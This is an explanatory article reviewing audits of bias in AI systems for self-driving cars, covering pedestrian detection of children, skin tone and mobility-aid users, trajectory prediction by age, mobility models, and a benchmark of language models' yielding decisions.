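Developers have improved AI largely by using bigger models, more data and more computing power. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, a 2023 paper, argued that the resulting smooth improvement can hide systematically worse performance for particular communities. Later experiments found that increasing scale narrows some gaps, widens others and leaves many unchanged.

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 language models, small by current standards, using computing budgets that varied up to 100-fold. They compared how well the models predicted written English from different countries. Predictions improved for every country as computing increased. With each tenfold increase, the gap between Canadian and US English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, but the gap with US English widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigerian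 English and by 0.5 to 0.9 for Sri Lankan English. Predictions generally improved faster for varieties with more speakers online. In contrast, gaps between academic subjects, such as the humanities and the sciences, shrank markedly.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sarridis and colleagues on whether model size or the amount of data matters more. Held and colleagues found that model size drove the changes in the gaps, while more text at a fixed model size left them almost unchanged. Sarridis and colleagues found no significant relation between model size and worst-group accuracy on the misleading car pictures, but a moderate correlation (0.41) between dataset size and that accuracy. The tests measure different things, and the studies also varied the amount of data differently. Held and colleagues added text from the same collection, whereas Sarridis and colleagues compared 24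 datasets, so a larger one could also contain different kinds of images.

More data from the same source can still help rare groups if they appear in it at all. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 100 billion web images and captions with models trained on a random tenth of them, using equal computing power. Telugu, an Indian language, made up about 0.036% of the collection, or roughly 3.6 million examples in the smaller set and 36 million in the larger. With the larger set, results barely changed on standard Western-centered tests but improved significantly on tests of cultural diversity, and less common languages gained more than common ones.

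Wang and colleagues also report that the larger dataset reduced disparities between groups. Their figures support this for geographic regions but hardly for income. With the larger dataset, the gap in recognizing everyday objects across households of different incomes fell from 29.9 to 29.0 points in the smallest model, rose from 29.8 to 30.4 in the middle one, and fell from 33.0 to 32.1 in the largest.

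Cleaning the data has mixed effects too. Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on a curated dataset of about 2 billion images had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. But Wang and colleagues found that quality filters hurt performance on culturally diverse images. A filter may remove misleading examples, unusual ones, or both, so developers need to check whom it excludes.

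*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that larger models and more data improve both predictions of road users' movements and simulated driving. These average gains do not show whether wheelchair users benefit as much as other pedestrians. A group can also be better off even when the relative gap between it and others widens. If a detector's miss rate fell from 10% to 5% for wheelchair users and from 4% to 1% for everyone else, the ratio between the two rates would double, but the detector would miss half as many wheelchair users.

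## What audits of pedestrian detection found

Audits of pedestrian detectors have most consistently found that the detectors miss children much more often than adults. The evidence that detection rates differ by skin tone is weaker than press coverage suggested. Tests on people with mobility aids have mostly measured whether a detector labels the aid correctly rather than whether it detects the person.

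### How auditors count a miss

A detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers choose a threshold and discard every box that scores below it. An auditor then compares the remaining boxes with those that human annotators drew. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In most of these audits, an IoU of at least 0.5 counts as finding the person, and a group's miss rate is the share of its members without such a match. Auditors cannot calculate a false-alarm rate by group in the same way, because a false alarm, such as a box around a signpost, contains no person whose age or skin tone could be recorded.

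Miss rates depend heavily on the threshold. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European street scenes. One detector, F2DNet, missed 3.6% of people when the team kept every box, 11.4% at a threshold of 0.25 and 39.5% at 0.75. It also missed people standing with their legs straight and together more often than people with their legs apart or bent, and that gap grew from 2.9 percentage points at 0.25 to 10.8 at 0.75. A lower threshold finds more people but produces more false alarms, which can cause dangerous braking when no one is there.

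### Skin tone in 2019

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) compared how well detectors found people with lighter and darker skin in BDD100K, the US driving dataset. They sorted people by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to predict how easily skin burns, counting types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. Even the same annotator labeled skin type inconsistently on different occasions when the images were very small, so the team kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test set.

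The audit used average precision instead of a miss rate. This score combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are wrong, across the whole range of thresholds, and higher is better. The averages for eight models were:

| IoU required | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| 0.75 | 67.1% | 55.9% |

Detection accuracy barely differed between lighter- and darker-skinned people under the usual standard for how closely a box must fit a person. The gap appeared when the box had to fit tightly, so the detectors seem to have found both groups about equally well but placed boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. With a loose box, a car can still detect that someone is there, but it could misjudge where that person is.

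Even the gap at 0.75 is uncertain. The team calculated that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points because of who happened to be in the sample. Confirming a 5-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. All eight models showed the gap at 0.75, but they were tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement is weak evidence that the gap would appear with other people. Wilson and colleagues also saw the pattern in the larger training set, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

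They then looked for causes. Removing people who were partly hidden slightly widened the gap at the 0.75 threshold, to 12.5 points. Darkness did not explain the gap either. One model had a 5.5-point gap in daytime images but did better on darker-skinned people at night, though only 15 of them appeared in night images. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite the audit as showing lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light, but it did not find that. Tripling the weight of darker-skinned people in training raised the detection score for them from 53.5% to 58.3%. It also raised the score for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed by only about a point.

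### Children

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) used the published outputs of 33 detection methods on the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of urban photographs, and labeled each person as a child or an adult and as male or female. The best 24 methods all missed children more often than adults, as did 27 of the full 33. The average difference was 4 percentage points across all 33 methods (the paper says "0.04 percentage points", but its figures are fractions) and 7 points across the best 24, which on average missed children 1.4 times as often as adults. The difference between women and men was about 1 point and not statistically significant.

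The result of 24 out of 24 is based on only about 41 children, who appeared in 7% of the 589 boxes. Every method was tested on the same children, so if they happened to be unusually hard to detect, every method would have done poorly on them. Brandão also notes that a single annotator did the labeling and that the photographs were not driving scenes. Most of the methods are now of historical interest, since only two used deep neural networks.

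*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), whose final version is titled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, used much more data. The team tested eight neural-network detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons (by day and by night) and BDD100K. Two annotators labeled 19,524 adults and 591 children, all at least 50 pixels tall and at most slightly hidden. They agreed closely on age, with a kappa of 0.83 to 0.93, compared with about 0.42 among the annotators of Fernández Llorca and colleagues. The two figures are not strictly comparable, partly because Li's annotators had no "unknown" option for age.

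On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The "20.14%" gap is the difference between these rates in percentage points. In relative terms, the detectors missed children about 85% more often than adults.

The detectors varied widely around this average. Faster R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, while CSP missed about 38% of adults and 50% of children. CSP had the smallest gap of the eight detectors, at 13 points compared with 21 for Faster R-CNN, but it missed about twice as many children. A developer who chose a detector by its gap alone would therefore make children less safe. Brandão makes a similar point about the best method in the earlier audit, which missed children almost twice as often as adults but still found more children than the next-best method.

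To check whether the shortage of children had distorted their result, Li and colleagues randomly discarded up to 80% of the adults and recalculated the gap, which barely changed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the miss rate is calculated separately for each group, and removing adults at random should not change their rate much anyway. The check also does not address a shortage of children in the training data. Stronger evidence is that the detectors missed children more often than adults in all four datasets. In the early version, the difference was statistically significant for 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

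### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

News reports in 2023, including IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children*, cited a 7.52% disparity between light-skinned and dark-skinned people from this audit. That figure came from an early version of the paper. The later version reports a gap of 0.44 points in the opposite direction, with the detectors missing lighter-skinned people slightly more often.

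The tables in the two versions show where the change came from. The later figures below combine the revised paper's results for three levels of image contrast.

| Detector | Early: lighter | Early: darker | Later: lighter | Later: darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.1% | 38.8% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 10.8% | 38.8% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.4% | 3.7% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
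| ALFNet | 42.6% | 44.0% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 61.4% | 64.8% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 52.9% | 54.9% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| PRNet | 59.7% | 59.4% | 59.7% | 59.4% |

YOLOX and RetinaNet produced nearly all of the early gap. The average difference among the other six detectors was about a quarter of a percentage point. In the early version, YOLOX and RetinaNet each missed 38.78% of darker-skinned people, or 306 out of 789. Two detectors with different designs are unlikely to miss the same number by chance. A fault in running or scoring them, such as losing the outputs for one batch of images, is a likelier explanation. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, but it fits them well. In the later version, results changed for all four detectors that the team had taken from one software toolkit and stayed the same for the four from elsewhere. The later introduction still lists skin tone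 among the significant biases, although two sentences later it gives the gap as 0.44%.

The corrected result agrees with that of Wilson and colleagues, as both audits found almost no difference between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people when they counted a person as found at an IoU of 0.5. Li's team used Wilson's labels for BDD100K, with the same 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people as in the 2019 training set. But the average difference of 0.44 points combines small gaps in both directions. All four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, while three of the four specialized pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often. Both audits also rely on people who appear large in the image, so neither can rule out a larger gap at a distance, where early warning matters most.

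### Size, occlusion and light

Children may be harder to detect because they look smaller. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected people both tend to have small bounding boxes. *Age Should Not Matter* (2022) tested this explanation more directly by varying the size of the images given to a detector. The detector missed considerably fewer people in larger images. With the smallest images it did very badly on children, even though its training data contained equal numbers of adults and children. Some people with large boxes still went undetected, so size was not the whole explanation.

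The same paper argues that a shortage of children in the training data is not the cause. When the team added mirrored copies of the children's images, the miss rate for children did not change in two of three training runs, while the rate for adults fell in those runs. But mirrored pictures add no new children, postures or clothing. In another experiment, a much larger set of pictures of people of all ages cut the miss rate by up to 3.9 points for children and 0.4 for adults, so more varied data may help children.

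If detectors miss children mainly because of their size, they may have no particular difficulty with childlike features, but the children are no safer. A person's height in an image, in pixels, is roughly the camera's focal length in pixels times the person's real height, divided by their distance from the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.8 meters tall is 50 pixels tall in the image at a distance of 36 meters, and a child 1.2 meters tall is 50 pixels tall at 24 meters. If the detector needs 50 pixels to find anyone, a car traveling at 50 km/h has almost 0.9 seconds less to stop for the child, because it covers the 12-meter difference in that time.

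If detectors miss children more often because they appear smaller in images, a sharper camera or a detector that handles small figures better would help even without more pictures of children in the training data. An auditor could find out how much of the gap would remain by comparing detection rates for children and for adults whose bounding boxes are the same height. Brandão tried to limit the effect of size by using only people close to the camera, but a child in that set still appears smaller than an adult at the same distance.

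Occlusion, where something hides part of a person, can't explain much of the measured gap between children and adults, because Li's team excluded people who were substantially hidden. On a real street it could widen the gap, since a parked car that hides an adult's legs can hide most of a child. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.25, hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 12.2 points for joints in the arms and shoulders and 4.7 for the eyes, ears or nose.

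Poor light makes detection worse for everyone and seems to affect women more. In the early version of Li's audit, the detectors missed about 20% of both men and women by day, but 36.6% of men and 40.1% of women at night. All eight detectors did worse on women at night, six of them significantly so. In the revised version, the gap also grows in dim light. Over all conditions it is only 1.19 points, so a single overall comparison would have hidden most of the difference at night.

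Too few children appear in the night and rain images to conclude much about how light and weather affect their detection. The gap between children and adults grew from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night, but the night images include only about 70 children, so chance could easily explain the difference. The average gap was almost the same in dry weather (21.3 points) and rain (21.6). Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias, since three of the four specialized detectors no longer showed a significant age gap in rainy images, but the significance disappeared because those images contained only about 20 children, judging by the percentages.

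### Newer detectors and real cars

The audit by Khoshkdahan and colleagues included two sizes of YOLOv12, a general object detector released in 2025. The audit had no labels for age, skin tone or mobility aids, so it cannot show whether the gap for children has closed. Instead, a program sorted people by posture, using the annotated positions of their joints.

At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people with their legs straight and together 6.8 points more often than others, and people with straight elbows 4.9 points more often than those with a bent elbow. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, which is a particular concern because people crossing in front of a car are usually seen from the side. The gaps were in the same direction among people more than 110 pixels tall, so small figures did not cause them.

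Rarity does not explain all of these differences. About three-quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, yet detectors missed them more often than those with bent elbows. Perhaps a bent elbow gives a body a more recognizable outline. These results are therefore a poor basis for predicting how well a detector finds a wheelchair user, whose knees are bent but whose legs may be partly hidden by the chair.

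At a threshold of 0.5, an older Cascade R-CNN model trained specifically on pedestrians performed better than the larger YOLOv12. Cascade R-CNN missed 8.1% of people and had a leg-posture gap of 2.1 points, while the newer YOLOv12 missed 27.5% and had a gap of 14.8 points. Further training on pedestrians reduced the smaller YOLOv12's posture gap but increased the disadvantage for people seen from the side.

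None of these audits tested a car in service. Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, told The Next Web (2023) that manufacturers do not publish details of their detection software, but that it typically builds on the same open-source systems. Zhang was confident that it has the same problems. A Waymo spokesperson disagreed, saying that the company's vehicles use more than cameras, according to Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color*.

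Waymo's objection is a good reason not to treat the audited miss rates as rates for its cars. Lidar does not need daylight, and, as Brandão points out, a moving car sees the same pedestrian in many successive images, so it has more than one chance to detect them. Some of the tested detectors were also plainly unfit for the road. CSP, for example, missed more than 90% of both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people in the BDD100K night images. But extra sensors and repeated images may not close the gap in miss rates between groups, because a child is a smaller target for lidar too, and lidar training data can be unbalanced in the same way. Only miss rates by group, measured on the complete system at realistic distances, could show whether the gap remains.

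Simulation can supply some of the cases that street recordings lack. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that simulated scenes revealed disparities that a limited dataset could not. The paper also proposes comparing confidence scores across groups. This could expose a problem before the detector misses anyone, because a pedestrian detected with a score of 0.3 will go undetected if the developer raises the threshold to 0.5.

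### Mobility aids

For *PMMA*, Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers in a university parking lot in Montreal from a 4-meter pole and annotated more than 28,000 images. They trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories of people. The table gives average precision at an IoU of 0.5 for the three best detectors on six of those categories.

| Category | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
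|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without an aid | 66.2% | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Cane user | 16.2% | 16.6% | 26.0% |
| Walker user, walking | 46.9% | 71.6% | 33.1% |
| Walker user, resting | 79.5% | 77.7% | 73.1% |
| Person propelling a wheelchair | 88.9% | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| Person seated in a pushed wheelchair | 97.6% | 97.3% | 93.3% |

The detectors scored far higher on wheelchair users than on people without a mobility aid, and lowest on cane users. They often labeled cane users as ordinary pedestrians, presumably because a cane is so thin, and a box counts toward a category only if its label is also correct. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the detectors overlooked most cane users.

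Suppose a detector puts a box around 95 of 100 cane users but labels 80 of them "pedestrian" and 15 "cane user". Its miss rate is 85% if only the "cane user" label counts, but 5% if either label counts. A car would brake for any of the 95. The wrong label could still matter later, if the car or a traffic light has to allow extra time for someone who may cross slowly.

A high category score is more informative, because a detector cannot name a person correctly without finding them. YOLOX's score of 88.9% implies that, at a low enough threshold, it found at least roughly that share of the people propelling wheelchairs. But the conditions were favorable, because the detectors had trained on footage from the same parking lot on the same day, with the same three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The volunteers were graduate students who did not need the aids, so the test did not include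 the bodies and postures of people who do. The equipment people use in daily life also varies much more. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* has a more varied test set of 467 wheelchair photographs, but it tests only how well models sort chairs by type. Each photograph is known to show a wheelchair, so the test can't measure how often a car would miss one in the street.

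An earlier dataset produced a similar pattern. For *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, Sharma, Hade and Tian (2022) collected 2,000 public-domain images and sorted the people in them into four classes: children, older people, people with a visible disability, and everyone else, whom they called "non-vulnerable". They trained five detectors on this dataset, BGVP. The disability class generally scored best, perhaps because wheelchairs and other aids have regular, recognizable shapes. With YOLOX, for instance, it scored 0.68 on a stricter form of average precision, against 0.48 for the non-vulnerable class.

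Older people had a low average score of 0.41 across the five detectors, but many of the errors were again about labels. The class covered anyone without a visible disability who looked 50 or older to the paper's first author, and some detectors often found these people but labeled them "non-vulnerable". Sharma and colleagues also observed that the detectors often found no pedestrian at all in dark images, but they describe this as a problem for every category and give no miss rate for each.

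Neither dataset therefore shows how often an ordinary detector misses people with mobility aids. The detectors in both tests were trained on many examples of such people, whereas developers who use nuScenes would normally train and score theirs without the wheelchair class. A more relevant test would run a detector trained on ordinary driving data on images of people with and without aids at similar distances, and count any "person" box in the right place as a correct detection. *PMMA* is public and could be used for a first attempt, though its images were taken by a raised camera and show people from a different angle than a car's camera would.

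Liu and colleagues also tested tracking, which links the boxes around one person from frame to frame. On one test video, their best combination of detector and tracker split 35 real tracks into 451. The count includes people without aids, so it does not show a disparity. But each time a track breaks, a system can lose its record of how the person was moving, even if the detector finds them again in the next frame.

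## What audits of motion prediction and yielding decisions found

After a car detects a pedestrian, it must predict where that person will go and decide whether to stop. Researchers have audited these steps much less than detection. The main audit of motion prediction, by Xu and Wang, found that two predictors were usually less accurate for children and older people than for other adults. The size of the gap is uncertain, and the audit has no results for disability. Tests of language models that make stopping decisions do cover disability, and one small model stopped for only 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed.

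### From half a second of video to a forecast

Xu and Wang cut the footage in JAAD, PIE and TITAN into two-second tracks. The predictor gets the first 0.5 seconds of each track and forecasts the other 1.5. At 30 frames per second, the rate in JAAD and PIE, it gets 15 frames and forecasts 45. Its only input from each frame is the coordinates of the box around the pedestrian. It has no information about faces, canes or traffic lights, so it can be less accurate for children only if their boxes differ in size or movement.

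*BiTraP* (Yao, Atkins and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the two predictors in the audit. A neural network reads the observed boxes in order and condenses them into a list of numbers, which BiTraP uses to estimate the box's position at the end of the forecast, called the goal. It then fills in the path by working forward from the current position and backward from the goal. Older predictors built each step on the one before, so their errors accumulated. The other predictor, SGNet, estimates a series of goals along the way instead of a single endpoint.

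To score a forecast, Xu and Wang compare it with the boxes that annotators drew around the real person. For a given moment t, the mean squared error over N tracks is, in simplified notation,

MSE_t = (1/N) Σ (y_i,t − ŷ_i,t)²

where y_i,t is the real position in track i and ŷ_i,t the predicted one. The unit is squared pixels.

BiTraP-D and the basic version of SGNet make one forecast per track. The audit also included BiTraP-NP, which makes 20. Xu and Wang used publicly available trained models for JAAD and PIE, but trained the models for TITAN themselves with the default settings.

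### Children and older people

The table shows which age group had the highest mean error, with the difference from adults where the audit's text gives one.

| | JAAD | PIE | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiTraP-D | Children (+23%) | Children (+217%) | Children (+25%) |
| SGNet | Children | Children (+254%) | Older people |
| BiTraP-NP, best of 20 | Adults | Children | Older people |

SGNet's mean error for older people on PIE was also about 42% higher than for adults. Men and women had similar errors.

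The PIE figures for children look so large partly because the errors are squared. An increase of 217% means the squared error was 3.17 times as large, which corresponds to forecasts that missed by about 1.8 times as many pixels. SGNet's 254% increase corresponds to missing by about 1.9 times as many.

Distance from the camera could explain some of this gap. At half the distance, the same error in meters covers twice as many pixels, which quadruples the squared error. If annotators label unclear distant figures as adults, as Xu and Wang suspect, the people labeled as children would tend to be closer to the camera, and their pixel errors would be larger even if the predictor were equally accurate in meters for both groups. To account for the whole BiTraP-D gap on PIE, the children would have to be a little over half as far away as the adults. The audit reports no adjustment for distance. Comparing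 children and adults at similar distances, or measuring the errors in meters, would help test this explanation.

A few very bad forecasts can also dominate a mean. Most of the errors in the audit were small, but some of BiTraP-D's errors on PIE reached nearly 100,000. Suppose the test set has 20 tracks of children, and the forecasts are 20 pixels off for 19 of them (a squared error of 400) and 200 pixels off for the other (40,000). The mean is 2,380. If every adult track had an error of 400, the mean error would be 495% higher for children, even though the predictor did as well on 19 of their 20 tracks as it did on the adults' tracks. PIE has only about 17 children, so one or two of them could have this effect.

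Xu and Wang therefore added the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the errors of both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The error of 40,000 then counts only as the largest, and would have the same rank if it were 1,000. By this test, all three models' errors differed significantly between older people and adults in PIE and TITAN, with p-values for BiTraP-D far below 10⁻¹⁵. Many comparisons between children and adults were not significant, particularly on the same two datasets. Xu and Wang attribute this to the small number of children, but a few extreme errors would also produce a large gap in means without much difference in ranks.

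This makes the evidence for older people firmer than the evidence for children, at least on PIE and TITAN. But the tiny p-values make the results look more certain than they are. The test assumes that every error is an independent observation, even though consecutive tracks overlap by half and one pedestrian can supply several of them.

Extreme errors also matter for safety, even when they are rare. If a predictor is right about 19 children and very wrong about the twentieth, the car may hit the twentieth. A more useful safety measure would be how often the error for each group is large enough to change whether the car brakes.

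On JAAD, all three models predicted older people better than adults. Xu and Wang first suspected the age labels, because JAAD gives ages mainly for people near the camera, while the models train on everyone. They retrained the models only on people with age labels, but the result remained. They attribute it mostly to noise and peculiarities of the sample. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the models "consistently" make larger errors for older people.

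The differences between age groups became more significant as the forecasts got longer. This matters because a 1.5-second forecast covers only a small part of a slow walker's crossing. Someone who walks at 0.8 meters per second needs 12.5 seconds to cross a 10-meter street. The audit can't show whether a predictor would expect that person to still be in the road when the light changes.

The report's summary lists disability with age and gender as a basis for comparing pedestrians, but the results don't include it. The age data can't show how well a predictor works for wheelchair users, and it would be risky to assume that they resemble either group the audit measured. A seated adult has a shorter bounding box than a standing one, so a predictor that uses only bounding boxes might treat a nearby wheelchair user like someone standing farther away. It might also work well, since a wheelchair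 often moves more smoothly than a person on foot.

Bae and Xu (2022), in *Discovering and Understanding Algorithmic Biases in Autonomous Pedestrian Trajectory Predictions*, had already tested two predictors on three datasets and reached the same main conclusions, including the finding for children and older people. Xu worked on both studies, and the finding has not yet been checked independently. Both studies leave it to future work to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the algorithm.

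### Keeping the best of 20 forecasts

A person at the curb may step off or wait, and a single forecast halfway between the two would describe neither. BiTraP-NP handles this by drawing 20 forecasts at random from its predicted range of futures. The usual scoring method is generous because it counts only the forecast with the smallest error for each track. Xu and Wang followed this convention but criticize it, because a car on the road can't identify the best forecast before the person acts.

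The convention can hide exactly the failures that an audit is looking for. Suppose that each draw has probability p of matching the person's real direction. The chance that at least one of 20 independent draws does so is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

| Share of forecasts in the right direction | Chance that at least one of 20 is right |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 20% | 99% |
| 90% | Almost 100% |

If a predictor's forecasts are right 90% of the time for people on foot and 20% of the time for people who roll backward, the two groups' best-of-20 scores could be almost identical. A car using those forecasts would still get the second group's direction wrong four times out of five.

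Training can reward the same behavior. Yao and colleagues trained BiTraP-NP with a "best-of-many" loss, which counts only the sampled forecast closest to the real path. They chose this loss to encourage variety, and it does keep the model from collapsing all its forecasts into one average path. But it does little to make the model sample the right path often.

Best-of-20 scoring measures only whether the real path was among the 20 forecasts. That would matter for a very cautious car that braked for any of the 20, but most cars would also need estimates of how likely each path is. Yao and colleagues report a second measure that comes closer to assessing this. It draws 2,000 forecasts and estimates how much probability they give to what the person actually did. An audit could compare that score across age groups, but Xu and Wang did not use it.

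Scores on recorded data also don't measure what the car does with a forecast. *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving* describes experiments in Tartu, Estonia, where researchers built published predictors into working driving software to see whether the standard measures suit real conditions. No such test has yet compared results across groups of pedestrians.

### A predictor trained in another country

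*Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when a predictor is applied to people who behave differently from those it was trained on. The study used recordings of 60 people in each country who crossed the same virtual street while wearing a headset. Participants in Japan waited longer and chose larger gaps between cars than those in Germany.

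The team trained models on one country's participants and tested them on the other's. The table gives the average distance in meters between the predicted and real paths for one type of model, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Every test used people who were not in the model's training data.

| Information given to the model | People tested | Trained in same country | Trained in other country |
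|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior before entering the road | Germany | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Behavior before entering the road | Japan | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| The same, plus the situation on entering | Germany | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| The same, plus the situation on entering | Japan | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With only the earlier information, a model trained on data from Germany was about 19% less accurate for people in Japan than one trained on data from Japan. The gap nearly disappeared when the model also received the distance and speed of the cars and the distance to the zebra crossing at the moment the person stepped into the road. Training on the wrong population seems to reduce accuracy most when the model has little other information, as in the earlier example where it had no data on the wheelchair's recent motion.

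This is encouraging, but it may not apply to disabled pedestrians. The two national groups differed mainly in when and where they chose to cross. Someone who moves unusually will keep doing so after entering the road, so information from that moment might help less. Participants also had to be able to cross a 9-by-8-meter room in a headset, which probably excluded many of the people whose movements would differ most from a model's training data.

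### Where people go over days and weeks

Other models work on a scale of days, predicting which shop, clinic or park someone will visit next. Companies and planners use them for advertising, route suggestions and decisions about services. *Mind the Gaps* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) audited one trained on the phone locations of about 4.9 million people in Texas from January to mid-April 2021. The model lists 20 places for each person. The audit counts the list as correct if the person visits at least one of them in the following week.

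| Group | Estimated accuracy, by ZIP code area | Estimated accuracy, by county |
|---|---|---|
| White | 39.0% | 38.3% |
| Hispanic | 35.5% | 35.9% |
| Asian | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| Black | 33.5% | 35.1% |

The phone data did not include race or ethnicity, so Kumar and colleagues inferred each person's home area from where their phone was at night and combined the model's accuracy in each area with census figures. Suppose two areas have equal numbers of users, the model is 40% accurate in the first and 30% in the second, and White people make up 80% of the first and 20% of the second. The estimated accuracy is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% = 38% for White users and 32% for everyone else. The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate for all groups within an area.

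The audit measures whether the model works better in places where White people tend to live, so it cannot detect differences between people living in the same area. The gap between White and Black users shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.2 when the areas are whole counties, because larger areas blur the differences between groups. The true gap between individuals could be larger or smaller than either figure.

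Accuracy depended strongly on geography. It was generally higher in northeastern Texas, which is more densely populated and has more data, than in the sparsely populated west. But in Dallas and Houston the model often did better in the suburbs than in the center, which the paper attributes to the many places that lie close together downtown. If so, part of the racial gap may exist because some neighborhoods are harder to predict, not because there is too little data about the people in them.

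Kumar and colleagues found the same general order in a follow-up experiment in Tarrant County, where they also tried a sampling remedy. They sorted users into four clusters by travel patterns, matched each cluster's size to a group's share of the population, and named the clusters after the groups. The result adds little support because the procedure includes no check that the people in the "Black" cluster are Black.

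The method would be even less suited to studying disability, because it can detect gaps between groups that live in different places, and disabled people live in nearly every ZIP code. The scoring rule would also make the model look less accurate for people who seldom go out. If every place a person visits has an independent 10% chance of being on the list, someone who visits ten places has a 65% chance of at least one match, while someone who visits one place has a 10% chance. Low accuracy does not always harm people. Someone whom an advertiser can't predict may get less relevant suggestions but also a little more privacy.

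*Towards Inclusive Mobility Modeling* (Wang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined how closely synthetic bike trips match those of older cyclists. Planners sometimes use synthetic trips, which a model generates to resemble real ones, because they reveal less about individuals. The data covered about 1.5 million rides from Jersey City's bike-sharing system between 2016 and 2020. Riders aged 65 and over took 0.9% of them, while riders aged 18 to 35 took 51.3%. The team trained models on rides by all riders, only young riders or only older riders, then compared the synthetic trips with older riders' real trips.

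The first kind of model was a Markov chain, which picks each destination according to how often riders went there from the current station. Older people's real trips averaged 1,004 meters. The chain's trips were 4.5% longer than that when it was trained on everyone, 6.3% longer when trained on young riders and 2.0% shorter when trained on older riders. The differences were modest and in the expected direction.

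The paper's more dramatic results are doubtful. It reports that training on everyone made older riders' destinations look far too varied, with an entropy of 4.41 instead of 1.82. Entropy measures how evenly the trips are spread over the stations. A sequence of n trips can have an entropy of at most log₂ n, which it reaches when every trip ends at a different station. The synthetic sequences were supposed to average 7.2 trips, so their average entropy could be at most log₂ 7.2, or about 2.85. Either the sequences were longer than the paper states or the team calculated entropy another way, so the comparison may reflect a difference in length rather than behavior.

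The sequences also follow bicycles rather than people, because the data did not identify riders. The team joined all the older people's trips on the same bike, so one sequence could combine trips by several strangers. The "dwell time" between trips is therefore how long a bike waited between two older riders, not how long anyone stayed at a destination.

The second model, a language model called Qwen3-4B, did worse on most measures, but its errors in speed and dwell time came from fixed rules, not from anything about older people. The model generated only lists of stations, and the team used the rules to add the times afterward. One rule set the speed at 4.17 meters per second, although older riders' real average in the paper's tables is 2.41, so all three versions were about 72% too fast. Trip length did depend on training, and the version trained on older riders was the least accurate,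 with trips 18.4% too long.

The study still shows how averages can mislead. Young people's rides peaked around 8 a.m. and between 5 and 6 p.m., while older people's were spread over the day from about 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. A planner who looked only at total traffic would mostly see the commuters. Repeating the study with newer trips would be difficult, because the operator stopped publishing riders' birth years in 2021 to protect their privacy.

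### Whether the car stops

Some researchers now propose letting general-purpose AI models make driving decisions, hoping that their broad knowledge will help in situations that driving data don't cover. But that knowledge could also include human prejudice. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 US study by Goddard, Kahn and Adkins in which drivers were less likely to yield to Black pedestrians, who therefore waited 32% longer than White pedestrians. Long waits can lead people to take more risks when they cross.

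Yoldas and colleagues built a benchmark, FairYield, to look for similar patterns in AI models. For language models, which read text, they proceeded as follows:

1. They selected 3,346 street images, each with a single labeled pedestrian who was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame.
2. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, described each scene in up to five sentences.
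3. The team removed any mention of the pedestrian's gender and dropped scenes whose description already implied that the car had to stop. This left 3,157.
4. They made copies of each description that differed only in a stated trait, such as "blind", "autistic" or "nondisabled", and had each language model decide whether the car should stop.

Only the added words change between descriptions, so any difference in the answers must come from them. Street recordings can't offer this control. The team tested 13 disability-related labels, including some that people may find offensive, such as "normal", to see whether word choice mattered.

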